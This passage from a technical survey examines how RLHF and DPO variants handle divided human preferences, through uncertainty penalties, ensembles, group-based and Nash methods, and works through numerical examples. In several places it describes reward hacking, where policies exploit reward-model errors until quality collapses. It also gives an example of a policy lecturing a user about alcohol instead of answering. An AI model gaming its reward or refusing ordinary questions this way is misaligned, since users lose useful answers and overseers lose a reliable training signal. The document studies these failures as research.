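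Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2 because people are divided about it, while answer B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores are normally distributed, about 54% of people prefer A, but 31% give A a negative score and almost nobody gives B one.

With λ = 0.1, A's reward falls to 0.6 and B's stays at 0.80. Any λ above about 0.05 puts B ahead. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 88% of the time without the penalty and 12% with it. The policy still concentrates on one answer, but that answer is now B, which nobody minds, even though A's supporters are the majority. The penalty can lower the reward of a minority's favourite just as much. An answer that 30% of people score at 4 and 70% at −1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 5.25, so λ = 0.1 reduces its reward to just below zero.

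Now suppose A's spread comes from ten reward models that disagree because they trained on few answers like A. Then 1.0 is a poor estimate of A's average reward. If the true rewards of answers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate of 1.0 has a standard error of 2, the best guess for A is 0.2, because most of the high score is probably error. The best guess for B is 0.79, so B is the better choice. Policy training makes the problem worse because it favors answers with high scores. Among 100 answers with a true reward of 0 and errors of this size, the highest score will average about 5.

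None of this applies if the spread reflects differences of opinion. The mean of 1.0 may then be an accurate average over thousands of people, and more votes would leave the standard deviation at 2. Subtracting the variance means valuing agreement over average benefit. That may be reasonable when low scores record harm, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' test with harmful prompts, but differences in taste don't justify it.

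### Penalised scores in PPO

Lou and colleagues measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Their uncertainty-aware reward model (URM), the mean-variance model trained on ratings, predicts a variance for each rated quality, and they take the sum of these variances to represent the randomness of human preferences. For missing knowledge they use the largest gap between the scores in their three-model ensemble, URME:

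u(x, y) = max over i, j of ( r_i(x, y) − r_j(x, y) )

They then treat both measures alike, reasoning that a high value of either makes a reward unreliable. But the variance reflects more than differences of opinion. It was also much larger for multiplication problems such as 233 × 6,124, which stood in for unfamiliar data and whose answers aren't a matter of opinion.

In the PPO experiment, Lou and colleagues penalized responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. All three thresholds they tried gave higher win rates, and the most permissive did best. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses each round and the reward model ranks them into pairs. Training on all the pairs made the policy much worse. Training on only the less uncertain half produced a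 better policy than using the reward model recommended for that starting model. For a contested question, though, this kind of filter can remove all evidence that preferences are split, and training is then unlikely to change the proportions of answers the policy inherited from the reference model.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, argue that a variance means little by itself, since a standard deviation of 10 is small if the means are thousands apart. Their model, PURM, learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response from ordinary preference votes. Its measure of uncertainty is the overlap between two responses' reward distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they barely touch:

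BC = √( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

A response's uncertainty u is its average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier responses, and PPO maximises

r′ = μ − λ · u

If the earlier responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then u is 0.85 for A and 0.38 for B. Any λ above about 0.42 therefore ranks B above A, and the published code uses 10. An implausibly high score is a typical sign that a policy is exploiting an error in the reward model, but the measure can fail to penalize such scores. A response with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 would hardly overlap with the earlier ones, so it would escape the penalty until the policy had produced many like it.

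It is unclear whether PURM captures uncertainty from conflicting votes or from missing data. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the overlap peaked when about half were reversed. The peak may reflect sensitivity to conflicting votes, but random labels also pull all the means together, which increases overlap even if no standard deviation changes. The overlap was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data, which suggests sensitivity to missing data.

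The training code is another reason for doubt. The paper derives a loss that takes the logarithm of the average predicted probability, but the code in its appendix averages the logarithms. With that change, any spread increases the loss, so training pushes the standard deviations towards zero no matter how much people disagree. If the experiments used this code, any remaining spread mostly reflects unfamiliar data.

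The policy results are nevertheless encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and used a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, as a stand-in for true quality. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the second model's score collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it reached a higher peak and collapsed at around 3,000 steps. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models delayed the collapse only slightly. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since PURM without it (λ = 0) was only a little better than the ordinary model. With λ = 100, however, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. In one example, when a user asks how much alcohol they can drink per day, the policy trained on ordinary rewards lectures them for asking, while the PURM policy gives guidance.

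### Weighting the KL penalty by the variance

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the reward alone and make it more expensive for the policy to move away from the reference model on uncertain responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, extend the method to more models. The objective, with the constraint written as a penalty, is the average of

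r(x, y) − β · s(x, y)² · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Both papers give the best policy as proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/(βs(y)²)) and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's return relative to its risk. But the formula leaves out a constant that cancels only if every response has the same variance. In the example, a policy that follows the printed formula almost always produces B. Subtracting 1 from both scores doesn't change anyone's preference, yet the policy then almost always produces A.

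PPO treats the penalty as part of each response's score and stops changing the policy when the penalised scores are equal. At β = 0.1 with an even reference model, this happens when the policy gives A 82% of the time, compared with 88% under the ordinary KL penalty. The weighted penalty therefore makes the policy more cautious about A without reversing the order. However, the effect on a divisive answer depends on how the software computes the update. Maximising the objective exactly would lead to a policy that gives A only 30% of the time, because the weighted penalty, unlike a true KL divergence, can become negative when the policy avoids high-variance answers.

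The 2024 study computes the variance across ten scoring heads that share one Gemma-2B network and the same training data. On the four RewardBench datasets tested, the variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged above 4, about the same as A's in the example. This spread reflects limited data and randomness in training.

The 2025 study also gets variance from Gemini and DeepSeek models. It asks them to represent a diverse population judging the aesthetic value of a text and to return a range of scores, which should be wide where people would disagree strongly. The variance of that range is therefore a language model's estimate of how much opinions differ, yet the theory treats each score as a noisy measurement of one true reward. The evaluation uses the midpoint of the range as this true reward, so it can't detect any loss to people whose scores would fall at either end.

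Both studies trained many policies with each method and compared the resulting average rewards. The table shows the 2024 result and three of the seven model combinations from 2025. The last column gives the share of runs that scored below the reference model.

| Study and policy | Source of variance | Mean reward, PPO / cautious | Variance between runs, PPO / cautious | Runs below reference, PPO / cautious |
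|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Gopalan, GPT-2 | Ten scoring heads | 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.012 | not reported |
| Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.076 / 0.012 | 29% / 5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 36% / 7% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 / 29.25 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 48% / 41% |

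The cautious method gave more consistent results in every combination, but it lowered the mean reward in one of the two GPT-2 experiments. In the 2024 experiment, the reference model's mean reward was 0.19, and the cautious policies improved on it only a fifth as much as PPO did. If the results were roughly normal, about 39% of the cautious runs would have fallen below 0.19, against 27% of the PPO runs. The lower variance didn't reduce the risk in that experiment because the average gain had shrunk too much. In the 2025 experiment, the cautious policies' mean reward was at least as high as PPO's, and their risk was much lower.

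### Pessimistic distillation for DPO

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, address DPO's lack of a finite optimum when each pair has one vote. They first train a separate reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit margin matches the reward model's:

L = E[ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh )² ]

As before, h is the policy's log-odds of y₁ over y₂ minus the reference model's. If a reward model has learned from similar prompts that people split 70/30 in favor of y₁, the target for βh is 0.85, even if the only vote on this pair went to y₁. Distillation can therefore pass a calibrated margin on to a policy trained without sampling, but dividing by β still sharpens that margin, as in DPO.

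To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues use a set of plausible reward models and maximise the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference model:

max over π of min over i of ( E_π[r_i] − E_ref[r_i] ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Suppose one reward model scores A 1 point above B and another scores B 1 point above A. If the reference model chooses A and B equally often, any change lowers the expected score under one of the reward models, so the most cautious policy stays at 50/50. If the two reward models represent groups of people, either group can block a change, whether it makes up 70% of the population or 30%. This can protect a minority from ending up worse off than under the reference model, but the policy keeps the reference model's proportions instead of matching the population's.

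The loss that Fisch and colleagues use for training is different:

min over i of L(r_i) + γ · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

This loss fits the policy to whichever reward model it can match most easily, with a slight pull towards the reference model. The two objectives are equivalent if the set also includes every weighted average of its reward models, but not necessarily if it contains only a few separate models. In the example with two opposed models, this loss would fit the policy to one of them. At β = 0.1 and the largest γ in the experiments, 0.01, the policy would then give the answer that model scores highest more than 99.99% of the time.

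The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model relabelled all the comparisons, so the data contained no human disagreement. Fisch and colleagues selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Their ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When longer summaries won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best.

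Caution was appropriate here because the ensemble's uncertainty was about a bias that the researchers had added to the data. In real data, a reward model that favours short summaries might instead reflect the preferences of people who like them short. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the policy trained with the ensemble beat its starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 65.6% for a single distilled reward model and 64.2% for DPO. Most of the small gain over DPO came from distillation rather than pessimism.

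### Less weight for disputed labels

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treats dissenting votes as errors about a true label. If 70% of equally reliable annotators preferred response A and 30% preferred response B, RGPO would infer A as the true label. Its training objective favours pairs with high consensus.

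This inference, more than any reduced weight, removes B. Multiplying the DPO loss for a pair by 0.3 leaves its minimum in the same place. If the loss includes all 100 votes, the best implicit margin is still 0.85. If it includes only the inferred label, a sufficiently flexible policy still moves towards always answering A, but more slowly. RGPO reportedly outperforms widely used RLHF methods on alignment benchmarks.

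*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *Diverging Preferences*, goes further and treats minority labels as harmful to training. It studies image generators, and its definition of a minority label covers both annotators' errors and what it calls valid but niche preferences. In one example, 25 people compared two fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left image, a 72/28 split close to the running example, but the dataset's label came from someone who, like the other seven, preferred the right one.

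Their method, Adaptive-DPO, estimates how likely a label is to be a minority one from the model in training and earlier averaged copies of it. For each copy m, let h_m be the log-odds of the chosen image over the rejected one, minus the reference model's log-odds. Then

c = 1 − average of σ(ρ · h_m), v = variance of h_m across copies, u = v · c

The constant ρ sets the scale, and the method multiplies the pair's loss by 1/(1 + k₁u), where k₁ is a positive constant. It also adds a margin that pushes the model toward more confident predictions on pairs with a low u. The paper calls c "intra-annotator confidence" and v "inter-annotator stability", but c measures how much the model contradicts a label, and v measures how unstable the model's prediction is. Neither uses repeated votes or compares annotators. An annotator's slip, an unusual preference or a rare kind of image could each produce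 a high u. An obvious labeling mistake might not, because v is zero when every copy of the model disagrees with the label by the same amount, and the label then keeps its full weight.

Down-weighting individual votes changes the recorded split. If each of the 70 votes for A has weight 1 and each of the 30 votes for B has weight w, the fitted share for A is 70/(70 + 30w). That is 82% for w = 0.5 and 96% for w = 0.1, before division by β sharpens it further. The process can also reinforce itself, because votes for B contradict the model's prediction more strongly as it shifts towards A.

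To show that minority labels do harm, Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO. The model's ImageReward, an automated score of human preference, fell from 0.16 to 0.00, which cancelled about half of DPO's gain. But random flips are deliberate errors, so this isn't evidence that real minority tastes are harmful, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently. They also report better results than earlier methods on real preference data, but the automated scores they used measure general appeal, not whether the people who liked the right-hand image got what they wanted.

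### Opinion, missing data and reward hacking

| Method | Source of the estimate | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|---|
| URM | Predicted variance of ratings | Opinion, mixed with unfamiliarity |
| URME | Gaps between three reward models | Missing data |
| PURM | Overlap between reward distributions | Unclear, probably a mixture |
| Variance-weighted KL, ensemble | Spread of ten scores | Missing data and training noise |
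| Variance-weighted KL, prompted models | Imagined range of people's scores | Opinion |
| Pessimistic distillation | Reward models with different length biases | Uncertainty about bias in the data |
| RGPO | Annotators' votes and estimated reliability | Disagreement of any kind, treated as error |
| Adaptive-DPO | Copies of the model in training | Labels that are hard to learn, for any reason |

The PPO methods were designed to limit reward hacking, not to preserve minority preferences. In reward hacking, a policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. A policy that has learned to lecture people about alcohol, for example, serves neither the majority nor the minority. Defenders of these methods can fairly argue that losing some good but divisive answers is acceptable if it avoids many bad ones.

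The evidence on that aim is fairly good. PURM roughly doubled the number of steps before the collapse, and URM's penalty improved the policy's win rate. But PURM only delayed the collapse, URM's gain was an average, and the judges were reward models or language models. In the PURM experiment, the judge learned from the other half of the same datasets. If those datasets favour long answers, for example, both reward models will probably share that bias, and a policy that exploits it will appear to improve.

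In principle, a penalty can limit reward hacking without lowering an answer's score just because people disagree about it. Suppose people are divided over one answer, and the three members of a URM ensemble predict means of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for it, each with a standard deviation of 2. For another answer, where the reward models lack data, they predict means of −1.4, 1.0 and 3.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A score drawn from a randomly chosen member has a standard deviation of about 2 in both cases. But the largest gap between the means is 0.2 for the first answer and 4.8 for the second, so a penalty on this gap would barely lower the first answer's score.

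None of these studies tests whether such a penalty controls reward hacking as well as a penalty on the total spread does. Such a penalty would also miss any error that all the ensemble's members share. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only restore the divisive answer's mean reward of 1.0. At β = 0.1 the policy would again give A 88% of the time, so the 46% of people who prefer B would get it in 12% of answers.

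## Training on several reward functions or groups instead of one average

With uncertainty penalties, the policy is still trained to maximise one averaged reward. Developers can instead keep people's conflicting preferences in separate reward functions and combine them only when the system answers.

### Drawing from two sharpened policies

In the divided population described earlier, 70% of people favour A by a margin of 4 and 30% favour B by the same margin. A reward model fitted to their pooled votes favours A by 0.81. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the best policy for that reward gives A 99.97% of the time.

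Suppose developers instead train one policy on the majority's reward and another on the minority's. Dividing a margin of 4 by 0.1 gives log-odds of 40, so the majority policy practically always answers A and the minority policy practically always answers B. If the system sends 70% of requests to the majority policy and 30% to the minority policy, users get A 70% of the time.

Neither policy is calibrated, since even people in the majority pick A only 98.2% of the time. But sharpening only pushes each policy towards its own group's favourite, and β doesn't change the 70/30 weights. A small β brings the mixture closer to that split because it overrides the reference model. If the reference model gives A 20% of the time, the mixture gives A 65% of the time at β = 1 and 70% at β = 0.1. The number of wordings also stops mattering, because the majority policy takes view A nearly every time, whether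 it can express that view in one way or a thousand.

The lukewarm population, where everyone leans toward A by a margin of 0.81, produces almost the same votes but a very different mixture. However these people are divided, the two groups have the same reward, so both policies answer A 99.97% of the time. A mixture therefore preserves lasting disagreement between people but removes each person's hesitation.

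All this assumes that the two reward functions and their weights are known. In practice they have to be found, and the methods differ mainly in how they find them.

### Policies from a calibrated ensemble

Halpern and colleagues find them without knowing who cast which vote. Their pairwise-calibrated ensemble needs several votes on each pair, and its reward functions are weighted to reproduce the vote shares. They propose fine-tuning a separate policy on each reward function and describe three ways to use the resulting policies. The system can pick a policy at random according to the weights, which gives the 70/30 mixture above. It can pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared. It can also query all the policies and either show their answers side by side or merge them.

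The random draw gives a 70/30 split only if each policy nearly always chooses the answer that its own reward function scores higher. Halpern and colleagues show that this holds as β approaches zero, and they accept it as an approximation for other values. The approximation can fail badly for long texts. Suppose seven of ten reward functions score A higher by 0.85, the other three score B higher by 0.85, and the reference model makes B's text 14,000 times as likely as A's. At β = 0.1, the seven policies trained to favour A choose it only about a quarter of the time, so the mixture gives A 18% of the time instead of 70%. At β = 0.01, the mixture gives A 70% of the time, but such a weak KL penalty leaves little protection against reward hacking.

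A calibrated ensemble could also contain a reward function that almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that developers can remove extreme outliers with only a limited loss of calibration. But this measure can also treat a minority's reward function as an outlier. Suppose 20% of people disagree with the other 80% about everything. The majority's function then disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, and the minority's 80%. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and the cut-off is three times the lowest achievable disagreement, here 60%, pruning removes the minority's function.

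Halpern and colleagues trained reward models but no policies. As a stand-in, they generated 100 varied responses to each of 50 prompts and had every reward model in an ensemble rank them, because they expected a policy to tend towards the responses its reward model ranks highest. The rankings differed within each ensemble, though least for the Reddit summaries. Policies trained on these reward models would therefore probably differ too, but nobody has measured how often a mixture of them gives each answer on a contested prompt.

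### Predicting a belief, then answering

Yao and colleagues did measure the policy. Their Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) puts the mixture inside one model, which states a belief b, such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a reply that expresses it:

π(y|x) = Σ_b π(b|x) · π(y|b, x)

Training uses a separate loss for each factor. A calibration loss compares the model's probabilities for a set of belief tokens with the group's real distribution of opinions, and is lowest when the two match. A DPO loss then compares replies given a belief, and should favor the reply that fits it. Someone who thinks the European Union is doing well on climate and someone who thinks it is doing badly no longer give conflicting labels, because their votes fall under different beliefs. The DPO loss still sharpens the choice of reply for a given belief, but not the choice of belief.

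On the survey questions where DPO moved the policy away from the population, GDPO moved it closer. With Pythia-2.8B, the distance from the real distribution after GDPO was 0.068 for the United States, 0.083 for Pakistan and 0.087 for South Africa, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 before preference training and 0.33 to 0.39 after DPO. On a two-answer question with a 70/30 split, a distance of 0.068 means the policy's shares are off by seven to nine percentage points, while a policy that always gave the more common answer would be at 0.34 or 0.41, depending on the base of the logarithm. With GPT-2 Large, the distance after GDPO was larger, about 0.19 in each country. GPT-4o, when shown five examples of a country's opinions, had a distance of 0.53 or more.

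When Yao and colleagues trained with each of GDPO's two losses alone, the calibration loss closed much of the gap and the DPO loss did not. GDPO therefore gets the right proportions from direct supervision on survey counts, which avoids having to pass a split through preference training.

The distance also measures only the stated beliefs. GPT-4o judged that Pythia-2.8B's reply contained the belief it had just stated in 57% to 59% of cases after GDPO, which is better than the 39% to 47% after DPO but far from reliable. A model could therefore state beliefs in nearly the right proportions and still write replies that lean another way. One reply also can't show that GDPO represents minorities fairly. The paper offers as evidence a reply that calls the EU's climate policy a complete failure, the view of 8% of respondents, but a model that always gave that view would produce it too.

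In a test on real text, the belief was a star rating and the reply was an Amazon review of one of 692 films. GDPO again came closest to the real distribution of ratings, and its reviews matched their ratings more often than the other methods' reviews did. Ratings and survey answers already come in categories, but ordinary preference data doesn't, so Yao and colleagues suggest inferring the beliefs with software that detects the stance of a text. They also note that each group needs its own model.

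### Optimising for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the votes. This requires knowing which votes came from the same person and choosing the number of groups in advance. The method starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the model that makes that person's votes most probable. It then retrains each model on the votes of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

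The outcome is a single policy, not a mixture. At each step the algorithm finds the group u with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and makes a PPO update on that group's reward. The objective is

max over π of min over u of E_π[r_u] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

If each group in the divided population scores its favourite answer 4 and the other 0, a policy that gives A, the majority's favourite, with probability q has an expected score of 4q from the majority and 4(1 − q) from the minority. The lower of these scores is highest when q is 0.5, so the best policy under this rule is 50/50, and it would be the same if the minority were 3% of the population instead of 30%. Chakraborty and colleagues deliberately chose this egalitarian rule, which treats groups equally whatever their size, unlike proportional representation.

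The 50/50 result also depends on where each group's scale starts, which can't be determined from votes. Subtracting 4 from both of the minority's scores leaves every predicted vote unchanged, but B is now worth 0 to the minority and A −4. The minority is then the worse-off group whatever the policy does, and the best policy almost always answers B. The pessimistic objective of Fisch and colleagues avoids this by counting only the improvement in each reward over the reference model, whereas the published MaxMin algorithm compares the expected scores directly.

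Maximising the minimum works best when one answer can please both groups, as in the small experiment. GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated majority of 80% that wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% that wanted short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 annotators from two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the clustering had assigned every simulated annotator to the correct group. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on uneven mixtures of the two groups. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted group B's choices 70% of the time. When group A was ten times as large, that fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The table gives each policy's win rate against the untrained Tulu2-7B,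 with GPT-4 judging first by group A's preferences and then by group B's.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF, A / B | Single reward, equal groups, A / B | Single reward, 10 to 1, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Group B gains 10 to 15 points over the single reward for unequal groups in all three datasets, and group A does no worse. But the clustering step was trained on evenly mixed users, so the single reward for equal groups is the fairer baseline, and group B gains only 2 to 8 points over it. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

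### Inferring what kind of user is asking

A chatbot usually answers one person at a time, and that person would rather have an answer they like than one that suits a random member of the population. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) therefore infers a user type z, which is a list of numbers rather than a named group, from a few comparisons by the same person. An encoder network reads the comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for z. The reward model then scores each response given z. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's other choices and penalises the encoder when its distribution over z differs from a fixed prior.

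A few comparisons can be enough to show which group a user probably belongs to. Suppose a new user comes from the divided population, where 30% of people belong to the minority, and votes on another pair that divides the two groups just as strongly. A vote for the minority's favourite raises the probability that the user belongs to the minority from 30% to 96%. If only 60% of each group preferred their own group's favourite, the same vote would raise it to 39%.

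The variance measures the model's remaining uncertainty about the user, and Poddar and colleagues use it to choose which comparison to ask for next. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts the method to general preference data but sets the variance to zero during evaluation, which treats the model's best estimate of the user as certain.

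Policies can take z as an extra input and adapt to each user, but Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody. They used a pairwise classifier to keep the rewards within common bounds. They tested the policies in three simulated robotics environments. In the two language tasks, they tested only the reward models, which predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than the earlier methods.

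The encoder can also fail to distinguish users at all. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by reversing all of a user's votes to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working model gives the two clearly different values of z, but under posterior collapse they get the same value and the reward model learns to ignore z. Everyone then shares one averaged reward again, possibly without any sign of it in the method's output.

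### Steering with anonymous votes

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't require knowing who cast the training votes. People vote by choosing between recorded sequences of behaviour from simulated robots and cars. An encoder turns each sequence into a vector. For every vote, the method subtracts the rejected sequence's vector from the chosen one's, and principal component analysis then finds the main directions along which these differences vary. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since people may want more of something or less of it.

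A new user answers some comparisons. Directions that predict the answers well get more weight, and the weighted sum of directions is that user's reward function. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each user on that user's reward function.

These directions don't show that people disagree. The differences between chosen and rejected sequences would vary even if everyone wanted the same thing, because the sequences themselves vary. The method also doesn't estimate how many people want each thing, so without a user to ask, it has no proportions, such as 70% and 30%, for weighting its policies.

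Kalra and colleagues tested both the reward functions and the policies. In the hardest environment, a robot arm in a kitchen can do two, three or four tasks, and each simulated user wants one of them. The table shows how often the reward function predicted a user's held-out choices, and then how often the policy completed that user's task. A second version of the method is given the identity of the user who cast each training vote, as variational preference learning is.

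| Method | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 50% / 27% | 53% / 18% | 55% / 0% |
| Variational preference learning | 50% / 36% | 51% / 13% | 52% / 10% |
| New method, known annotators | 100% / 83% | 84% / 80% | 78% / 66% |
| New method, anonymous votes | 90% / 33% | 83% / 24% | 72% / 5% |

With four tasks in the kitchen environment, the anonymous version's reward is nearly as accurate as that of the version with known annotators, yet its policy succeeds only 5% of the time, compared with 66% for the other. The abstract calls the policies competitive, which fits other environments better. When an arm had to reach for one of four goals, the anonymous version scored 28.6, the version with known annotators 31.7 and variational preference learning at most 20.4. The kitchen results show that a reward can predict most of a person's choices and still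 train a policy that does not serve them, so every method here whose reward models alone were tested may have the same problem.

### Nash learning and preference cycles

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use neither groups nor a reward. They train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other, so it can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They then look for the policy that no other policy beats on average:

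π\* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither could do better by changing its answers while the other's stayed the same. During training, the policy writes one response and its opponent, a mixture of the current and initial policies, writes another. The predicted preference between the two responses is the reward.

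In the running example, suppose the policy gives A with probability q and its opponent gives A with probability q′. The policy's response then wins with probability

0.5 + 0.2 · (q − q′)

This is highest at q = 1 whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium policy always answers A, and would do so even after a 51/49 vote. With more answers, the equilibrium is still a single answer whenever that answer beats each of the others head-to-head. In the earlier example with four answers, 70% of people prefer A to every other answer, but a pooled reward model scores B highest. Nash learning correctly picks A, though the policy then never gives the other 30% an answer they prefer to A.

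A KL penalty keeps some of B. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates the result that the equilibrium is then unique, and Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the condition it satisfies:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^( P(y preferred to π) / τ )

A's chance of beating the policy is always 0.2 higher than B's, so the policy's log-odds of A over B are the reference model's plus 0.2/τ. If the reference model is even between the two, the policy picks A 88% of the time at τ = 0.1 and practically 100% at τ = 0.01. IPO trained on votes between A and B gives the same values. Calandriello and colleagues prove more generally that IPO reaches this equilibrium if the current policy keeps generating the pairs to compare. Continual sampling does remove the distortion from bad answers in a fixed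 dataset, which pulled IPO's split from 88/12 to 73/27. The policy soon stops producing those answers, and the split returns to about 88/12.

Munos and colleagues nevertheless argue that the equilibrium can fit the diversity of human preferences better than maximising a reward does. In their example, there are three responses and three types of people, and each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers response 1 to response 3, and type 3 prefers response 3 to response 2. The majority preferences form a cycle, so any single response would lose to another. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. A small change in the population, however, would switch a reward-maximising policy entirely from one response to another.

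The shares are equal because the example is symmetric, not because the method represents groups in proportion to their size. Suppose type 1 is 20% of people and the other types are 40% each. By the paper's formula, the equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 40% of the time each and response 3 20% of the time. Type 3 is twice as large as type 1 but gets its preferred response half as often. In a three-way cycle, each response's frequency depends on how lopsided the vote is between the other two, because the mixture is chosen to be unbeatable. If there is no cycle or tie, the equilibrium always gives the same response.

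The experiments trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to pick the better summary. They therefore measured win rates, which the equilibrium maximises, not whether the policy's answers reflect disagreement among people.

### Costs and badly drawn groups

The methods ask for very different information, and they leave the choice of viewpoint to different parties.

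| Method | What training needs to know | What decides the viewpoint in use | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ensemble | Several votes per pair | Random draw, user's choice, or all shown | Rewards only |
| GDPO | A group's distribution of labelled beliefs | The model draws a belief | Policy, on opinions and film reviews |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which votes share an author, number of groups | Nothing, since there is one compromise policy | Policy, with simulated annotators |
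| Variational preference learning | Which votes share an author | The user's earlier comparisons | Policy in simulated robotics, rewards in language |
| Anonymous steering | Votes only | The user's answers to new comparisons | Policy in simulated robotics and driving |
| Nash learning | Votes only | Nothing, since there is one policy | Policy, by win rate |

Only the random draw from an ensemble and GDPO are designed to produce a 70/30 split in the answers. The ensemble requires training and storing one policy per reward function, and GDPO requires one model per population. MaxMin-RLHF ends with a single policy, but *MPO* (2025) argues that training several reward models and then balancing them by reinforcement learning is resource-intensive and unstable. It proposes combining finished policies instead. Giving one policy the user's type as an input saves storage but risks posterior collapse.

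Developers might also group people by traits that miss much of their disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point to evidence that traits such as age and nationality explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Suppose half the population prefers A to B by 85/15 and the other half by 55/45, for an overall split of 70/30. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, a policy trained on the first half almost always gives A, a policy trained on the second gives it 88% of the time, and an equal mixture of the two gives it 94% of the time. If both halves instead split 70/30, training separate policies changes nothing, and the mixture gives A 99.98% of the time, as a single policy trained on everyone would.

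Averaging within a group still hides disagreement among its members, and to a user the result can look like stereotyping. Halpern and colleagues raise that complaint against telling one model to adopt a persona, an alternative that takes less compute, because models given such instructions often produce inconsistent or overly stereotyped answers. Separately trained policies can have the same problem. If 60% of a group hold a view, a policy trained on that group's reward at β = 0.1 expresses it 98% of the time. A system that assigns users to the group by nationality would then give the other 40% an opinion that is typical of their compatriots but that they don't hold. Inferring a user's group from their own answers to comparisons reduces this risk, if they are willing to provide them.

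Smaller groups would average out less disagreement, but each reward model would have fewer comparisons to learn from. With 10,000 comparisons split equally among 50 groups, each model would have 200.

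## When a model should reproduce disagreement

When 70% of people choose answer A and 30% choose B, a policy can sample the two answers in that proportion, always give A, or give one answer that describes the disagreement. Sampling in proportion preserves the split in the votes, but the most useful option for users depends on the question and on why the minority chose B.

### Four votes with the same split

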